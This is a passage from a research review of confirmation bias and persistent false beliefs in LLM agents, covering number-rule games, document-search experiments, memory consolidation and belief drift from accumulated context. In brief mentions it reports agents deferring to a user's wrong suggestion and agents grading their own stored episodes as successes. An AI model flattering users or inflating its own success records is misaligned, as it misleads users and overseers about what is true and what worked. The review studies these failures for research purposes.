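A reader can also miss evidence because of where it appears in the input. Nelson Liu and colleagues made this problem widely known in *Lost in the Middle* (2023), where they gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. The models of that time generally did best when the document was near the beginning or the end, and worse when it was in the middle. Unlike confirmation bias, this effect depends on position and would apply equally to evidence for and against a belief. It could still make an agent less likely to revise its first conclusion if that conclusion was at the top of the context window and the contrary evidence was in the middle of a long log.

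*DERELAB* is a more recent test of how readers handle larger inputs, though it varies a problem's complexity as well as its length. On problems with branching categories, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 97% with about 4 to 9 categories to 80% with about 20 to 60. In five of the nine model configurations that Sadhu and colleagues analysed, confidence in the correct answer also fell as more steps separated the new fact from the conclusion. Each extra step reduced this confidence by about 6 percentage points for Gemma 4 31B, but GPT-5.1 showed no such decline.

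A larger input also contains more irrelevant material, and models differ greatly in how well they ignore it. In the smaller branching problems, Llama 3.1 8B changed to a wrong answer after 36% of the facts that should not have changed its answer, compared with about 1% for GPT-5.1. Accumulated text can therefore change a belief as well as hide the evidence against it. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) calls such a change in a model's answers or actions a "belief shift".

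### Why the parts do not predict the whole

A retriever's bias and a reader's bias can offset each other. Consider again the filter that passes every document in favour of a false hypothesis and a quarter of those against it. An agent that ignores the filter moves towards the false hypothesis by an average of 0.184 in log-odds for each document it reads. Suppose that its reader also gives every opposing document 2.58 times the proper weight. The average change is then

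0.405 × (40 − 15 × 2.58)/55 = 0.01,

so the agent hardly moves. If the reader instead gives opposing documents half their proper weight, the average rises to 0.24. The figure of 2.58 comes from changes in probability on a single task, so it may not apply to log-odds or to documents. But the calculation shows that the same retriever could be nearly harmless with one reader and much worse with another.

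The component tests also leave out the step that could lock in a false belief, in which an agent's conclusion guides its next search. Bakke and Heggelund chose the slant of each search, and the verdict never influenced another one. Sadhu and colleagues used a program that chose the next fact regardless of the model's answer. If the agent's conclusion did guide its next search, a small bias could grow with each step, or a single failed repair could expose the mistake. Measuring this requires an agent that makes its own choices. Xiao and Yu's search experiments include a control that supplies the full evidence for comparison.

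## Experiments in which the agent chooses what to test and read

In two studies, agents choose their own evidence, so researchers can check whether an agent's current answer influences its choices and whether the agent abandons that answer when the evidence goes against it. One study adapts Wason's number task for language models, and the other has agents search small collections of documents.

### Testing a guess about numbers

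In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) show a model three numbers that fit a hidden rule. The model guesses the rule and proposes three numbers of its own. It is then told whether those numbers fit, but not whether its guess is right. It repeats these steps 45 times.

In one example, the starting numbers are 12, −36, −36 and the hidden rule is that all three are even. The model guesses that the second and third numbers must be equal. It tests 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6, which are compatible tests because they fit the guess. Both answers are "yes", so the model keeps its guess. In another example, the model makes the same guess but tests 2, 4, 6, which is an incompatible test because it does not fit the guess. The answer is still "yes", which shows that the guess was wrong.

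Jhaveri and colleagues measure confirmation bias with the ratio

I:C = total incompatible tests / total compatible tests.

The ratio is calculated from the tests in all of a model's games, counting each game's tests only up to the first correct guess. A ratio of 1 means equal numbers of compatible and incompatible tests, and 0.25 means that one test in five was incompatible. An unsolved game contributes all 45 of its tests, so for most models the ratio mainly reflects the games they failed to solve.

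Jhaveri and colleagues tested eight models, three of them both with and without a thinking mode, in which the model writes out long reasoning before it answers. Each model played 80 games with 16 rules. The starting numbers always fitted at least four of the rules. For example, −9, 55, −71 are all odd, have the largest number in the middle, include both signs, and include a multiple of 3. All eleven configurations ran more compatible tests than incompatible ones, with ratios of incompatible to compatible tests from 0.14 to 0.72.

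Success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without thinking mode to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached 78% with the special prompts described below. A game counted as a success if any of the 45 guesses was right, even if the model later abandoned that guess, so these rates may overstate how often a model settled on the right rule.

Jhaveri and colleagues ran three models both with and without thinking mode. In all three, thinking mode moved the ratio in the opposite direction from what would be expected if narrow testing were the main obstacle, because thinking should then have helped by broadening the tests.

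| Model | Success without thinking | I:C | Success with thinking | I:C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 0.35 | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 0.72 | 34% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 0.50 | 41% | 0.14 |

A model that reasons at length may be better at thinking of other rules that fit the same results. Some tests that are incompatible with a model's guess may also be accidents. One model guessed that all the numbers were prime and then tested 2, 4, 35, which could have been a deliberate attempt to disprove the guess or a mistake.

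Thinking mode helped more than the success rates show, because those rates include games the models won on their first guess, before testing anything. Without thinking mode, Qwen3-32B solved 33% of its games, but it solved 23% of all games on the first guess, so testing added 10 percentage points. With thinking mode, testing added 26 points. GPT-4o solved 11% of its games, all on the first guess, so testing never helped it find a rule it had initially missed.

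### Prompts that broaden the tests

Jhaveri and colleagues tried two prompts based on studies of people. "Think-in-Opposites" instructs the model to pick one feature of the example and test numbers with the opposite feature. "Dual-Goal" is the version described earlier in which the player looks for two rules, DAX and MED. Across the six configurations with thinking, the average success rate rose from 42% to 56%. The other five configurations showed no consistent benefit, since Think-in-Opposites raised their success rate by about 6 points and Dual-Goal lowered it by 6.

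The prompts usually raised the ratio too, but success did not depend on the ratio alone. With Think-in-Opposites, the success rate of the model QwQ-32B rose from 50% to 59% while its ratio stayed almost the same (0.36 and 0.37). In a shorter version of the task, the same prompt raised Qwen3-14B's ratio from 0.87 to 1.91, but its success rate stayed at 79%.

The researchers then tried to make the habit permanent through distillation, which trains a model to imitate outputs produced by another model or under another prompt. They recorded the tests that Qwen3-32B chose with the Think-in-Opposites prompt and trained the same model to choose them without that prompt. Its success rate rose from 41% to 64%.

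The training also helped Qwen3-32B on a different puzzle, the Blicket test, which psychologists developed for children. Certain objects switch on a machine, and the player must work out which ones and in what combination. Qwen3-32B solved 57% of these puzzles before training and 77% after. A smaller model trained the same way, Qwen3-8B, improved only from 32% to 34%, which could be chance.

On difficult mathematics problems, each model had up to five retries after being told that its answer was wrong. Training raised the final accuracy of the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, from 33% to 60% on one set of problems and from 30% to 40% on another. The larger model's gains were too small to distinguish from chance. These retries are an easier test of open-mindedness than most agents face, because the feedback left no doubt that the model had made a mistake.

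A prompt that sets out a procedure doesn't always help newer models. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), agents plan experiments to identify the mechanism behind a simulated system. With a four-step prompt, accuracy fell from 61% to 57% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 52% to 46.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, and from 47% to 46.5% for GPT-5.4, though all of these changes could be due to chance.

### When a compatible test is the wrong one

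Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge Klayman and Ha's point that a compatible test can also prove a guess wrong. They reply that their hidden rules are generally broad, though some are narrow. For example, the numbers 79, 43, 31 could come from the rule "all prime" or "all positive". A model that guesses "all positive" when the rule is "all prime" can discover its mistake with a compatible test such as 8, 6, 4, which fits the guess but breaks the rule.

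*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) uses games designed to avoid this problem. In one of them, the player sees the names of a bat, a seabird and a tarsier, and the hidden rule is "animals". All three are vertebrates, so the player is likely to start with a guess that is too narrow. A player who guesses "vertebrates" and names only other vertebrates will always hear "yes". To find the mistake, the player has to name something that isn't a vertebrate, such as an insect.

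Twelve models each played 100 games. The more often a model chose tests it expected to fit its guess, the fewer games it tended to win (a correlation of −0.78). Models without extended reasoning expected 66% to 82% of their tests to fit. GPT-5.2-Chat, the most successful model, expected only 27% to fit. Its I:C ratio was therefore about 2.7, higher than the average for Wason's most successful students. This suggests that some newer models test broadly without a special prompt, although GPT-5.2-Chat still lost a quarter of its games.

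Each model also acted as the experimenter, so a model that misclassified animals could have given itself misleading feedback. Bertolazzi and colleagues checked a sample of the feedback by hand and found that such errors had no clear effect on success. A correlation across models can't show that broader tests caused their success, because a more capable model could be better at both choosing tests and thinking of the right category.

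### Committing early

An agent can also run varied tests but interpret all the results in terms of its first idea. In *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents*, Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues (2026) gave agents a system with three to five inputs and one output. The agents set the inputs, observed the output, and tried to find the equation connecting them, such as D = A + B/C. The seven models were older ones, including GPT-4o and models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Without examples or guidance, none solved more than 16% of the equations.

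Knežević and colleagues examined a sample of the runs and concluded that models tended to commit early to their first hypotheses and interpret new evidence as support for them. Qwen2.5-32B repeated an earlier hypothesis in 44% of the runs in which it proposed more than one. Models also patched failed hypotheses. One changed E = A×B + C×D to E = A×B + C×D − 11, although the equations in the main task contained no constants.

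The 44% comes from only about 16 runs, and repeating a hypothesis is reasonable if the new data fit it. Poor experiments could also explain some of the failures. Without guidance or examples, the three models in the sample changed one input at a time in only 22% of their experiments. In the rest, they usually changed several at once, which makes it hard to tell which input affected the output.

That figure rose to 92% when the agent was instructed to change one input at a time, explain each effect, and propose a hypothesis at set points. With this guidance, Qwen2.5-32B solved 20% of the equations, up from 6%. The guided version also included a checker that reported whether the agent's hypothesis was correct, but the checker alone raised the success rate only to 9%.

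Even with guidance, Qwen2.5-32B soon stopped improving. It had solved 22% of the equations with three inputs after one cycle of experiments and hypotheses and 28% after two, and it was still at 28% after five. Knežević and colleagues suggest that models may be biased towards their early hypotheses, though the remaining equations may have been too hard for Qwen. Llama 3.3 70B kept improving over all five cycles, from 28% to 41%.

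Two runs of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, in *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) show a similar pattern. The model had to work out the law governing a simulated world in which a force changed over time. The runs differed only in the random seed. In one, the model noticed after its first experiment that its probes' velocities were oscillating, chose a suitable timescale for its next experiments, and found the law within four rounds. In the other, it made a false discovery early on and then ran shorter experiments that missed the changing force. The false discovery may have led it to choose those experiments, but one pair of runs can't establish that.

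### Having nothing else to test

An agent may keep testing its favourite idea because it can't think of another. The shorter version of Jhaveri and colleagues' task gives this explanation some support. In that version, they listed the possible rules and told the models that all were equally likely. Qwen3-32B's ratio was 1.00 without any prompt to consider opposites, compared with 0.14 in the main task. However, the shorter games also differed in other ways and allowed only four tests each.

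In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) tested the explanation more directly. Their agents look for the best of 160,000 simulated protein variants and can make only 60 measurements. A high reading may be luck, so the agent must decide when to measure a promising variant again and when to try a new one. Karim and Keon compared the models with simple scripted strategies. Two of these strategies, which used 24% and 38% of their measurements for repeats, found better variants than any of the models did.

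Repeats made up 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's measurements, 91% of DeepSeek V3.1's and 94% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. GPT-6.1 Sol was closer to the scripted strategies at 44%. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake of repeating too few measurements, only 14%, and often chose its winner from a single reading.

Karim and Keon gave the three models that repeated measurements most a summary of the model's own readings, a description of how the variants' values arose, or a list of untried variants. The summary and the description changed the share of repeats by at most 5 percentage points, but the list reduced it in all three models. Most variants don't work at all, and the simulation rejected them, so a model that had to think of new variants itself often found none worth measuring.

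Repeating a measurement can reveal that the first reading was a fluke, so it is not evidence of confirmation bias. An agent that has run out of alternatives can also look just like one that favors its first idea. The checkout agent might have kept examining the database because it had not considered the payment module. A developer could test this by giving the agent a list of components to check.

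### Searching a small fictional world

In Xiao and Yu's search experiments, the agent has to find and open the evidence, whereas in the experiments described so far it always learned the result of its test. They tested ten models in 1,000 fictional worlds, each with a question and 19 to 29 documents, most of them a sentence or two long. All the names are invented, so a model can't answer from memory.

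The researchers' first experiment changed the order of the search results. One question was who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. The first page of results contained a document that correctly named Ines Ashdown, one that wrongly named Maren Morrow, and an irrelevant one. The researchers swapped the two documents that gave names and changed nothing else on the page. Putting the wrong name first raised the share of wrong answers by 8 to 66 percentage points in nine of the ten models. The tenth, Claude Fable 5, failed to respond too often for a reliable estimate.

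As a control, Xiao and Yu gave the models all the relevant documents in full at the start. The order then had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models. This suggests that order matters more during a search, but the searching agents also had weaker evidence. They had only three steps, enough to run one search and open two documents, so an agent that opened both conflicting documents had one source on each side. The control models had three documents supporting Ashdown and two supporting Morrow.

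Agents reached the wrong answer in different ways. When the wrong name, Morrow, came first, Claude Opus 5 opened the document supporting Ashdown in only 58 of 200 runs. It never chose Morrow in those 58 runs, but did in 43% of the others. MiniMax M2.5 opened the document in 181 runs and still chose Morrow in 66% of them.

### Continuing down a dead end

The second experiment tested whether earlier work on a dead end keeps an agent there. In one question, the agent had to identify the organization that the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. Four documents lead to the answer, Cobalt Laboratories. Another trail starts with the organizing committee and leads to an unrelated company. Xiao and Yu began some runs with a fabricated record of ten steps along the wrong trail and then asked the agent to continue.

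A long record could distract a model regardless of its content, so other runs began with ten steps of irrelevant searches, in the same format as the dead-end record and within 5% of its length. The measure was whether at least one of the agent's own subsequent searches returned mostly documents from the right trail.

Qwen3-Next switched to the right trail in every run with no record, in 87% of runs with the irrelevant record, and in 23.5% of runs with the dead-end record. Having any record therefore accounted for 13 points of the 76.5-point drop, and the record's content accounted for the other 63.5. The content lowered the switching rate by 4 to 17 points in seven other models and did not lower it in MiniMax M2.5. Most models left the dead end in most runs, although a single search was enough to count as leaving.

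People may persist with a failing plan because they want to justify their own decision. To test whether agents do the same, Xiao and Yu described the same ten steps either as the agent's own work or as notes from a previous assistant. They detected no difference in how often any model switched plans. Qwen3-Next, the model most affected by dead ends, switched slightly less often when the work was supposedly someone else's, so its persistence doesn't look like an attempt to defend its own choices.

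### Starting with a wrong answer

The third experiment tested the effect of giving the agent a hypothesis at the start. One question asked who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three firsthand records from the time supported the correct answer, Dagny Vantiel, while three later records credited Maren Corvane. In the control condition, the agent received only the question. In the other condition, the user added that they believed the answer was Maren Corvane but were unsure, and asked the agent to check.

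The agent has eight steps for searching and reading. A good approach is to search for the title of the work, open documents that name each person, and give more weight to the firsthand records. The agent can fail by retrieving only documents about Corvane, by not opening the documents about Vantiel, or by reading them and still answering "Corvane".

The table compares about 200 pairs of runs for each model. Each arrow goes from the rate without the user's suggestion to the rate with it. The last column covers only runs in which the agent opened counter-evidence.

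| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Retrieved counter-evidence | Opened counter-evidence | Gave the wrong name after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76% → 21% | 76% → 21% | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 76% → 35% | 76% → 33% | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34 | 76% → 66% | 58% → 26% | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 76% → 75% | 75% → 68% | 23% → 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 76% → 75% | 76% → 74% | 1% → 25% |
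| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75% → 75% | 75% → 74% | 5% → 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 | None detected | 76–80% → 76–81% | 74–77% → 75–78% | 0–1% → 0–1% |

The two GPT-5.6 models mostly failed to obtain the evidence. After the wrong suggestion, they retrieved counter-evidence much less often, but they seldom followed the suggestion once they had opened a document against it. Luna's retrieval rate fell to 27% of its original level. This is similar to the earlier example of a filter that let through a quarter of the opposing documents, except that the 27% applies to whole runs rather than to each document.

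Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 mostly failed to use the evidence. They opened it about as often as before (slightly less often in MiniMax's case) but were much more likely to give the wrong name afterwards. Qwen3-Next was in between. It usually retrieved counter-evidence but opened it less than half as often as before. It may still have seen the documents' answer, because the nine-word search snippets often included the person's name.

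The three Claude models in the last row show that an agent can check a wrong suggestion properly. This doesn't seem to require unusually thorough testing. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), agents look for features, patterns of activity inside a language model that correspond to concepts. Opus 5 repeatedly wrote its own texts to test a leading candidate before accepting or rejecting it, while Sonnet 5 did the opposite. Yet the two models matched an expert's choice of feature about equally often, and neither lost accuracy in Xiao and Yu's experiment.

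### Why more reading did not always help

Xiao and Yu tried two instructions on six of the models, always with the wrong suggestion in place. One told the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. It had the following effects, in percentage points.

| Model | Change in runs that opened counter-evidence | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40 |
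| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34 | +30 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7 | −10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1 |

The instruction worked as intended on the first three models, which had been missing the evidence. GLM-5 was already opening the evidence, so the instruction must have changed how the model used what it read. Its accuracy rose by more than the wrong suggestion had lowered it, so the instruction may also have fixed some other weakness, such as declining to choose an answer, which GLM-5 did in about a fifth of its runs.

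MiniMax M2.5 read more but did worse. Three documents support each person, so an agent that opens them all still has to decide which sources to trust. The instruction may also have hurt MiniMax when it had already found the right answer, because evidence against "Vantiel" is evidence for "Corvane". Xiao and Yu did not test this explanation.

The other instruction was to open at least one source for each candidate the agent had seen. It helped Luna and Sol about half as much as the first instruction did, made no clear difference to Qwen3-Next, and lowered MiniMax's accuracy by 12.5 points. An agent that has retrieved only documents about Corvane can follow this instruction without learning that Vantiel exists.

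### Confirmation bias, deference or matching words

The user suggested the wrong name, so the errors could reflect trust or sycophancy as well as confirmation bias. Some trust would be reasonable, since people who suggest an answer are often right. When the user suggested the right name, accuracy rose by 2 to 30.5 points.

Xiao and Yu also had the agents state a hypothesis of their own before searching. This changed accuracy by between −6 and +9.5 points, and the only statistically significant change was an improvement. The result does not establish that deference to the user caused most of the errors, because the agent's own hypothesis usually differed from the user's in content as well as in origin. An agent that has never heard of the Tannerholt Meridian Tables, for example, has no reason to guess "Maren Corvane". A fair comparison would give the agent the same wrong name from another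 source, such as an early document.

The search tool makes Luna's and Sol's results harder to interpret. It ranks documents by the words they share with the query, and the documents that credit Corvane contain her name. Exactly three documents support her and each search returns at most three, so a query that includes her name can return only documents that support the wrong answer.

Luna included the suggested name in 79% of its queries when the user had mentioned it, compared with 14% when the user had not. The share of its searches that returned mostly support for the wrong person rose from 40% to 84%. Sol's queries changed almost as much. Opus 5's changed less, with the name included in 16% of queries without the suggestion and 29% with it.

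Luna may have wanted to confirm the suggestion, but it may also have been following instructions. The user had asked it to check whether Corvane was the author, and searching for her name is an obvious way to do that. An agent that wanted to prove the user wrong could have typed the same query and received the same three documents. Leung and Urminsky found a similar pattern in people, whose narrow search terms produced one-sided results even when they were not trying to confirm a belief.

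The effect could be weaker in a real collection, where a document that corrects a mistaken attribution often names both people. A search for Corvane might then return the document that shows she was not the author. This would not have helped the checkout agent, because the payment log never mentioned the database.

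## Experiments on accumulated context and stored memory

In most of the experiments so far, the agent began each task with no record of earlier work. An agent with persistent memory starts with its own past conclusions, and even within a single session, an agent's earlier answers stay in its context window. Xiao and Yu's experiment showed that records of dead ends can hold an agent back within one task. Other researchers have studied what happens as past conclusions and answers build up over many steps or tasks.

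### How a conclusion outlives its evidence

The checkout agent's note could stay in memory for months. It omits that evening's fall in traffic, and a search for "checkout timeouts" will find it whenever the problem returns. Suppose the agent then changes another database setting, traffic falls again, and the timeouts stop. The agent stores a second note in which a database change seems to have solved the problem. Anyone reading the notes later would count two successes for the database theory, although neither change tested it.

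Deleting the first note might not help. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) point out in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that the record of the second repair would remain, and that an agent drawing a lesson from it could write the same false rule again. They call this cycle "error reproduction".

Some agents also grade their own work. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) examines systems in which the agent, or a closely related model, scores each stored episode, and the score affects which episodes the agent reuses. If the checkout agent graded its repair as a success, it would be more likely to use that repair again.

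### Storing alternatives with probabilities

In the example from *Belief Memory*, the agent that stopped using an outside service had stored only "API X failed". The timeouts could also have meant the service was temporarily limiting requests. Changing the note to "API X is operational" would not help for long, because the next brief error would change it back.

The proposed remedy, BeliefMem, stores several candidate conclusions, each with a score between 0 and 1, and shows the agent the alternatives along with their scores. A new candidate starts between 0.7 and 0.9. When a later observation supports it with strength Δ, as judged by a language model, its score changes from p to

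1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ),

up to a maximum of 0.99. This formula is called noisy-OR. When an observation supports a competing candidate instead, the score drops to 0.25.

Suppose "API X failed" starts with a score of 0.7, and two more timeouts each support it with strength 0.5. The score rises to 0.85 and then to 0.925. A successful call would then lower the score to 0.25, and another timeout would raise it to 0.625.

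These scores don't follow Bayes' rule. Noisy-OR considers only how well an observation fits a candidate, and the checkout agent made the same mistake with the database warnings. The drop to 0.25 is the same whether a claim rests on one observation or fifty, so one misleading observation can undermine a true belief as easily as one good observation can undermine a false belief. The drop also suits the API example poorly, because a timeout fits both explanations but BeliefMem treats different candidates for the same fact as contradictory.

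In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, an agent using BeliefMem completed 59.9% of tasks, compared with 54.0% for the best rival memory system and 22.4% for an agent without memory. On questions about long conversations, BeliefMem using GPT-4o-mini had an F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answers) of 42.4, compared with 41.0 for the best rival.

BeliefMem's success rate in ALFWorld fell to 28.7% when the researchers kept only the highest-scoring candidate for each fact. It was 51.8% when they kept all the candidates but hid the scores, so most of the difference came from having alternatives. However, several rival systems that store single conclusions did better than 28.7%, so removing the alternatives probably damaged BeliefMem in other ways too.

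The ALFWorld results show that BeliefMem improved performance, but not that it broke a self-reinforcing error, because the researchers built the memory beforehand from expert demonstrations and the agent's own mistakes never entered it. A separate test came closer by starting with 102 badly misleading memories and updating each one ten times with a mix of valid and misleading observations. The correct conclusion overtook the false one nearly twice as often in BeliefMem as in a memory that stored one conclusion at a time. BeliefMem therefore made better use of contrary evidence. But the researchers supplied that evidence, so the test can't show whether an agent that had given up on API X would ever call it again.

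### False claims that survive correction

The clearest case of a false belief persisting in memory is in *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026), which examined the logs of an agent using Reflexion. In this method, the agent writes a short diagnosis after each failed attempt and reads it before the next. The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now very old, and had up to 15 attempts at each of 134 ALFWorld tasks.

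In 16 tasks, at least half of the diagnoses after the first were near-copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 diagnoses for these tasks named the object the agent was supposed to handle. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in the coffee machine, but all 14 of its diagnoses were about a tomato and a microwave. The simulation restated the correct task at the start of every attempt, but the agent failed to use this information.

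A diagnosis can omit the object without being false, for example if it only suggests where to look first. But Dixit and colleagues list six tasks in which the agent replaced the correct object with another, and in three of these it also replaced the destination.

To test whether the notes caused the failures, the researchers reran the 16 tasks and erased the agent's memory before each attempt. On the first attempt, the agent solved two tasks that had previously taken seven and eight attempts. It still failed to solve the other 14 within ten attempts, so in most cases the false notes were not the only obstacle.

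A newer model, GPT-4o mini, named the correct object in every diagnosis, but it too solved only two of the 16 tasks. Task success is therefore a poor measure of whether an agent holds a false belief, because an agent can fail even when its belief about what to do is correct.

Dixit and colleagues also replaced the agent's open-ended diagnosis of its failures with a program that listed which actions had had no effect. The share of diagnoses that named the correct object rose from 0% to 86%, although the new prompt also repeated the task, which may explain much of the improvement. The agent solved three tasks, including one it had failed even without memory. In that task, it had kept following a search plan from a different room layout. After the list showed that an action had failed, the agent looked for another lamp.

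Other agents rewrite a single summary after every step, using the previous summary, their last action and the new observation. In *KEEPER*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) traced two false claims through one such agent's summaries. One summary placed the agent in the bathroom and described a metal pot as containing an unknown substance. The new observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The agent corrected its location but kept the claim about the pot.

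The pot claim remained through further rewrites, although the agent repeatedly observed that the pot was empty. The claim then became vague and disappeared, but the agent never recorded this observation. The agent corrected the location claim, but it later became wrong again, although the agent had not left the kitchen.

This is also a false belief that persisted despite contrary evidence. However, Choi and colleagues chose this run after seeing the results, and they don't claim that such errors are common. The model was small, with about 3 billion parameters. The researchers tried several training methods meant to improve the summaries, and some raised task scores, but they did not measure whether the agents then kept fewer false claims. They also warn that a summary can have fewer errors just because it leaves out information, including facts the agent still needs.

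### Lessons that make agents worse

Many memory systems turn records of past tasks into general lessons, a process called consolidation. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this on ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. They gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 puzzles it could already solve without memory. When the model wrote lessons from all 19 at once, it still solved every puzzle. When it updated its lessons after each puzzle, it solved only 52.6% of the puzzles after ten rounds.

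Accuracy fell less in a larger test. Over ten runs on 33 puzzles, it averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles, and 38.5% after ten passes.

Zhang and colleagues tested which part of the process caused the damage by varying the information and actions available to GPT-5.4 when it updated its memory.

| How the model updated its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Could rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
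| Could only add lessons, with the earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Could add and delete lessons but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Could only add lessons, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept the original records and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

The second and fourth rows are the most relevant to entrenchment. In both cases the model could only add lessons, but accuracy was 20 points higher when it couldn't see its earlier ones. This suggests that earlier lessons influenced how it interpreted new puzzles. A simpler explanation could be that the model writes less about a new puzzle when it sees a similar lesson already in memory.

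These experiments show worse performance but don't establish that a particular false belief persisted. Zhang and colleagues found faulty lessons in the memories. Some combined different kinds of puzzle, and others had lost the conditions under which they applied. In a simulated online shop, one stored procedure led the agent to keep clicking "Next" instead of "Buy Now", and deleting it improved the agent's results. That procedure worked like a false belief, but the researchers did not track whether the agent had seen evidence against it.

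Newer models can also lose accuracy as they use stored memory. Zhang and colleagues gave four models full control over their own memory files. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy rose from 40% without memory to a peak of 58%, then fell to 48% after 400 steps. GPT-5.5's went from 78% to 80%, then to 68%. Some decline from a peak is likely by chance, since the peak is the best result. But GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both finished 10 percentage points below their accuracy without memory.

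Wang and colleagues designed an agent that stores records of its past attempts and their outcomes. For each new task, it can write guidance based on the relevant records. It discards the guidance afterwards, which is one way to avoid keeping bad lessons. The researchers compared this agent with three other memory designs, using three models on household tasks, online shopping and elementary science experiments.

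| What the agent kept between tasks | Average success |
|---|---|
| Records, with temporary guidance | 59.9% |
| Records only | 53.5% |
| Records and lessons | 49.3% |
| Lessons only | 49.0% |

Lessons were therefore useful when the agent wrote them for the task at hand. In a more direct comparison, two versions of the agent both wrote guidance, but only one saved it for later tasks. Saving it lowered the success rate by 3.3 to 28 percentage points in all four tested combinations of model and task.

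Even lessons that a stronger model had approved could lower an agent's success rate. When GPT-5.5 screened the lessons before storage, the success rate of a lessons-only agent in the online shop rose from 38.7% to 46%. But when Wang and colleagues added the approved lessons to the agent that normally discarded its guidance, that agent's success rate fell from 56% to 44%.

These results also concern performance. To test whether errors were reproduced, Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson if the agent succeeded less often on tasks where it had retrieved that lesson. They then examined new lessons based on records of tasks in which the agent had used a flagged lesson. In most of the six combinations of model and task, these new lessons were more likely to be flagged themselves, in one case by 55 percentage points.

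Difficult tasks could produce the same pattern without any error passing from one lesson to the next. A lesson that the agent retrieves mainly for hard tasks will look harmful even if it is true. New lessons based on those tasks will probably also come up for hard tasks and look just as harmful. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the result as an association, not proof of a cause.

Another experiment measured the immediate effect of false lessons on 30 tasks involving everyday apps. The agent completed 23% of the tasks with no lessons, 40% with correct lessons, and 20% with incorrect ones. It completed only one fewer task with incorrect lessons than with none, so a false rule in memory doesn't always do much damage.

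### Beliefs that drift

An agent's beliefs can also change without a separate memory, because its context window fills up. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* measures this change. The researchers first ask a model a question, such as whether it supports a ban on single-use plastics. The model then debates another model, listens to its attempts at persuasion, reads long texts, or does research online. Afterward, they ask the question again.

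The experiments test actions separately by giving the model a task in which each option implies a view. For the plastics question, the model might have to choose between plastic and reusable utensils. The table shows how often the models' answers and actions changed.

| Model and activity | Stated view changed | Action changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
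| Grok 4, reading | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5, research | 1.7% | 9.9% |

Changes in the models' stated opinions often didn't match changes in their actions. After research, GPT-5 almost always gave the same opinion as before, but it changed its action about one time in ten. Part of that difference could be random, since a model may choose differently on a second attempt even if nothing has influenced it. When one model tried to persuade another, stated views mostly changed in the first few rounds, while actions continued to change as the conversation went on.

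These shifts are evidence against the idea that models rigidly keep their first answers. GPT-5 changed its stated view in more than half of its debates. Reading conservative texts also generally made the models' stated views more conservative, even though most of their initial answers to the political questions were progressive.

A model can change its view easily without responding well to evidence. The researchers replaced up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each political question with a placeholder and had the models read the rest. Grok 4 changed its view in 90% of cases after reading the full conservative texts and in 83% to 90% of cases after reading the censored ones. The general slant of a text may therefore have influenced Grok 4 more than the arguments about the specific question.

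Agents changed their stated views less after doing research than after reading. The researchers attribute this to the fact that the research agents tended to collect short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books. An agent that chose sources it already agreed with would also change its mind less, but the experiment did not test for this.

The study can't show whether the new views were false, because many of the questions were moral or political ones with no agreed answer. It also measured the views immediately afterwards, so they may not have lasted. Drift and entrenchment can occur in the same agent. The agent that pursued a tomato for 14 attempts first abandoned the correct task, then followed its own notes more closely than its current instructions.

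### Errors that lead to more errors

A model's earlier mistakes can also make new ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number attached. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of errors, and tested the model on the hundredth turn.

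The largest models were almost perfect when the history contained no errors, but they became less accurate as the number of errors in it grew. Sinha and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline came from new mistakes rather than old ones carried forward. They call this effect "self-conditioning" and suggest that it happens because models learn to continue the pattern of the preceding text.

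Performance got worse here without a false belief, since the model was not maintaining a wrong total or any other claim from one turn to the next. Larger models were no less affected. But Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Removing older turns from the context also reduced the effect in models that did not reason.

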